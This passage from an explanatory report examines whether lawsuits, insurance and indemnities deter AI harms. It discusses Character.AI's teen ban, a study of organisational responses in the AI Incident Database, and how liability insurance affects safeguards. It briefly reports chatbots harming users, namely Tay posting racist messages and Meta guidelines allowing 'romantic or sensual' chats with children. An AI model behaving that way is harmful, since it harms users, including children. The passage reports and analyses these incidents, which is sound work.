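The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but several other pressures came at the same time. Character Technologies attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the lawsuits, though a company defending itself in court has an obvious reason to leave them out. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the FTC was investigating how chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, affected children. California had passed a law on companion chatbots earlier that month, and two US senators had proposed barring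 minors from them the day before Character Technologies announced the ban. Meta also announced parental controls that autumn, after Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

The ban may also have cost the company little. Teenagers are less likely than adults to pay for a subscription, and the company was struggling to pay for the computing power that every conversation uses. If so, the ban is weak evidence of strong deterrence. The evidence would be stronger if a company had given up something profitable, or if companies that families had sued had changed more than similar companies that had not been sued.

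Nobody has published evidence that these changes reduced harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about whether the company could reliably identify minors. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step" but left in place the features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent.

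The effects of lawsuits and orders are more certain when they specify what must change. Detroit's police accepted limits on face matching as part of Robert Williams's settlement, and SafeRent agreed to restrict its scores. These terms bind only the defendants, so we cannot tell from them whether other police forces or screening companies became more careful.

### What organisations do after an AI incident

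The wider record is less encouraging. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports attached to them, mostly news stories. The database's editors had labelled 163 reports as responses by the organisations involved, but only five were official statements that the developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest were mostly reactions by victims, politicians and others, or quotes journalists had obtained. In the five official statements, the organisations promised to learn from the incident but gave no details of what they would do differently.

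Companies were no more likely to respond when they were easy to identify. The same organisation had built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Large technology companies that had harmed their own users engaged seriously if a regulator had power over the harm, and otherwise responded superficially or not at all. Richards and colleagues contrast two Microsoft cases. The company published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened an investigation within a month when it had harmed an organisation rather than individual users.

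The researchers found no response from the large developers in cases where another business had used their language model. This fits the worry that neither the developer nor the deployer takes responsibility.

The database cannot show how common any of this is. It relies mainly on English-language news, and a few editors submitted many of the reports. The comparison of regulated and unregulated harm is based on seven incidents. A company may also fix a fault without telling anyone, especially if its lawyers fear that a public statement would help a claimant, so the study is better evidence that companies seldom explain themselves than that they seldom improve. Still, other developers cannot learn from fixes that companies don't disclose.

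### Insurance and indemnities

Liability insurance can weaken deterrence because the insurer pays most awards. Suppose a developer expects to pay £400,000 a year in compensation, and a £100,000 safeguard would halve that. Without insurance, the safeguard saves £200,000 and is worth buying. If an insurer covers everything for a fixed premium, the safeguard saves the developer nothing. If the insurer cuts the premium by £150,000 for developers that have the safeguard, buying it makes financial sense again. An insurer can also refuse to cover companies that have not done certain tests, or make policyholders pay the first part of each claim.

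Insurers can only do this if they can tell safe systems from dangerous ones. They have decades of data on car crashes but very little on chatbots, and a single faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude claims over generative AI from general business policies. Others sell special cover, such as policies from the start-up Armilla that pay out if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. An exclusion leaves the full cost with the company, which gives it more reason to be careful, but a small company may be unable to pay the people it harms.

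Fines are often harder to insure against than compensation. The FCA, for example, bars the firms it regulates from insuring against its penalties. A £1 million fine may therefore deter a well-insured company more than £1 million in damages.

An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover the other side's losses. Microsoft promises to defend business customers of its AI products against copyright claims over the output, provided they keep its safety filters on. The condition gives customers a reason to take care, and the promise gives Microsoft a reason to make the filters work. Such indemnities usually do not cover discrimination or defamation. Developers' terms often require business customers to indemnify the developer against claims arising from their use of the system. This works if the customer caused the harm by misusing the system. If the model is at fault, the cost falls on a customer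 that cannot fix the model, and the developer has less reason to fix it.
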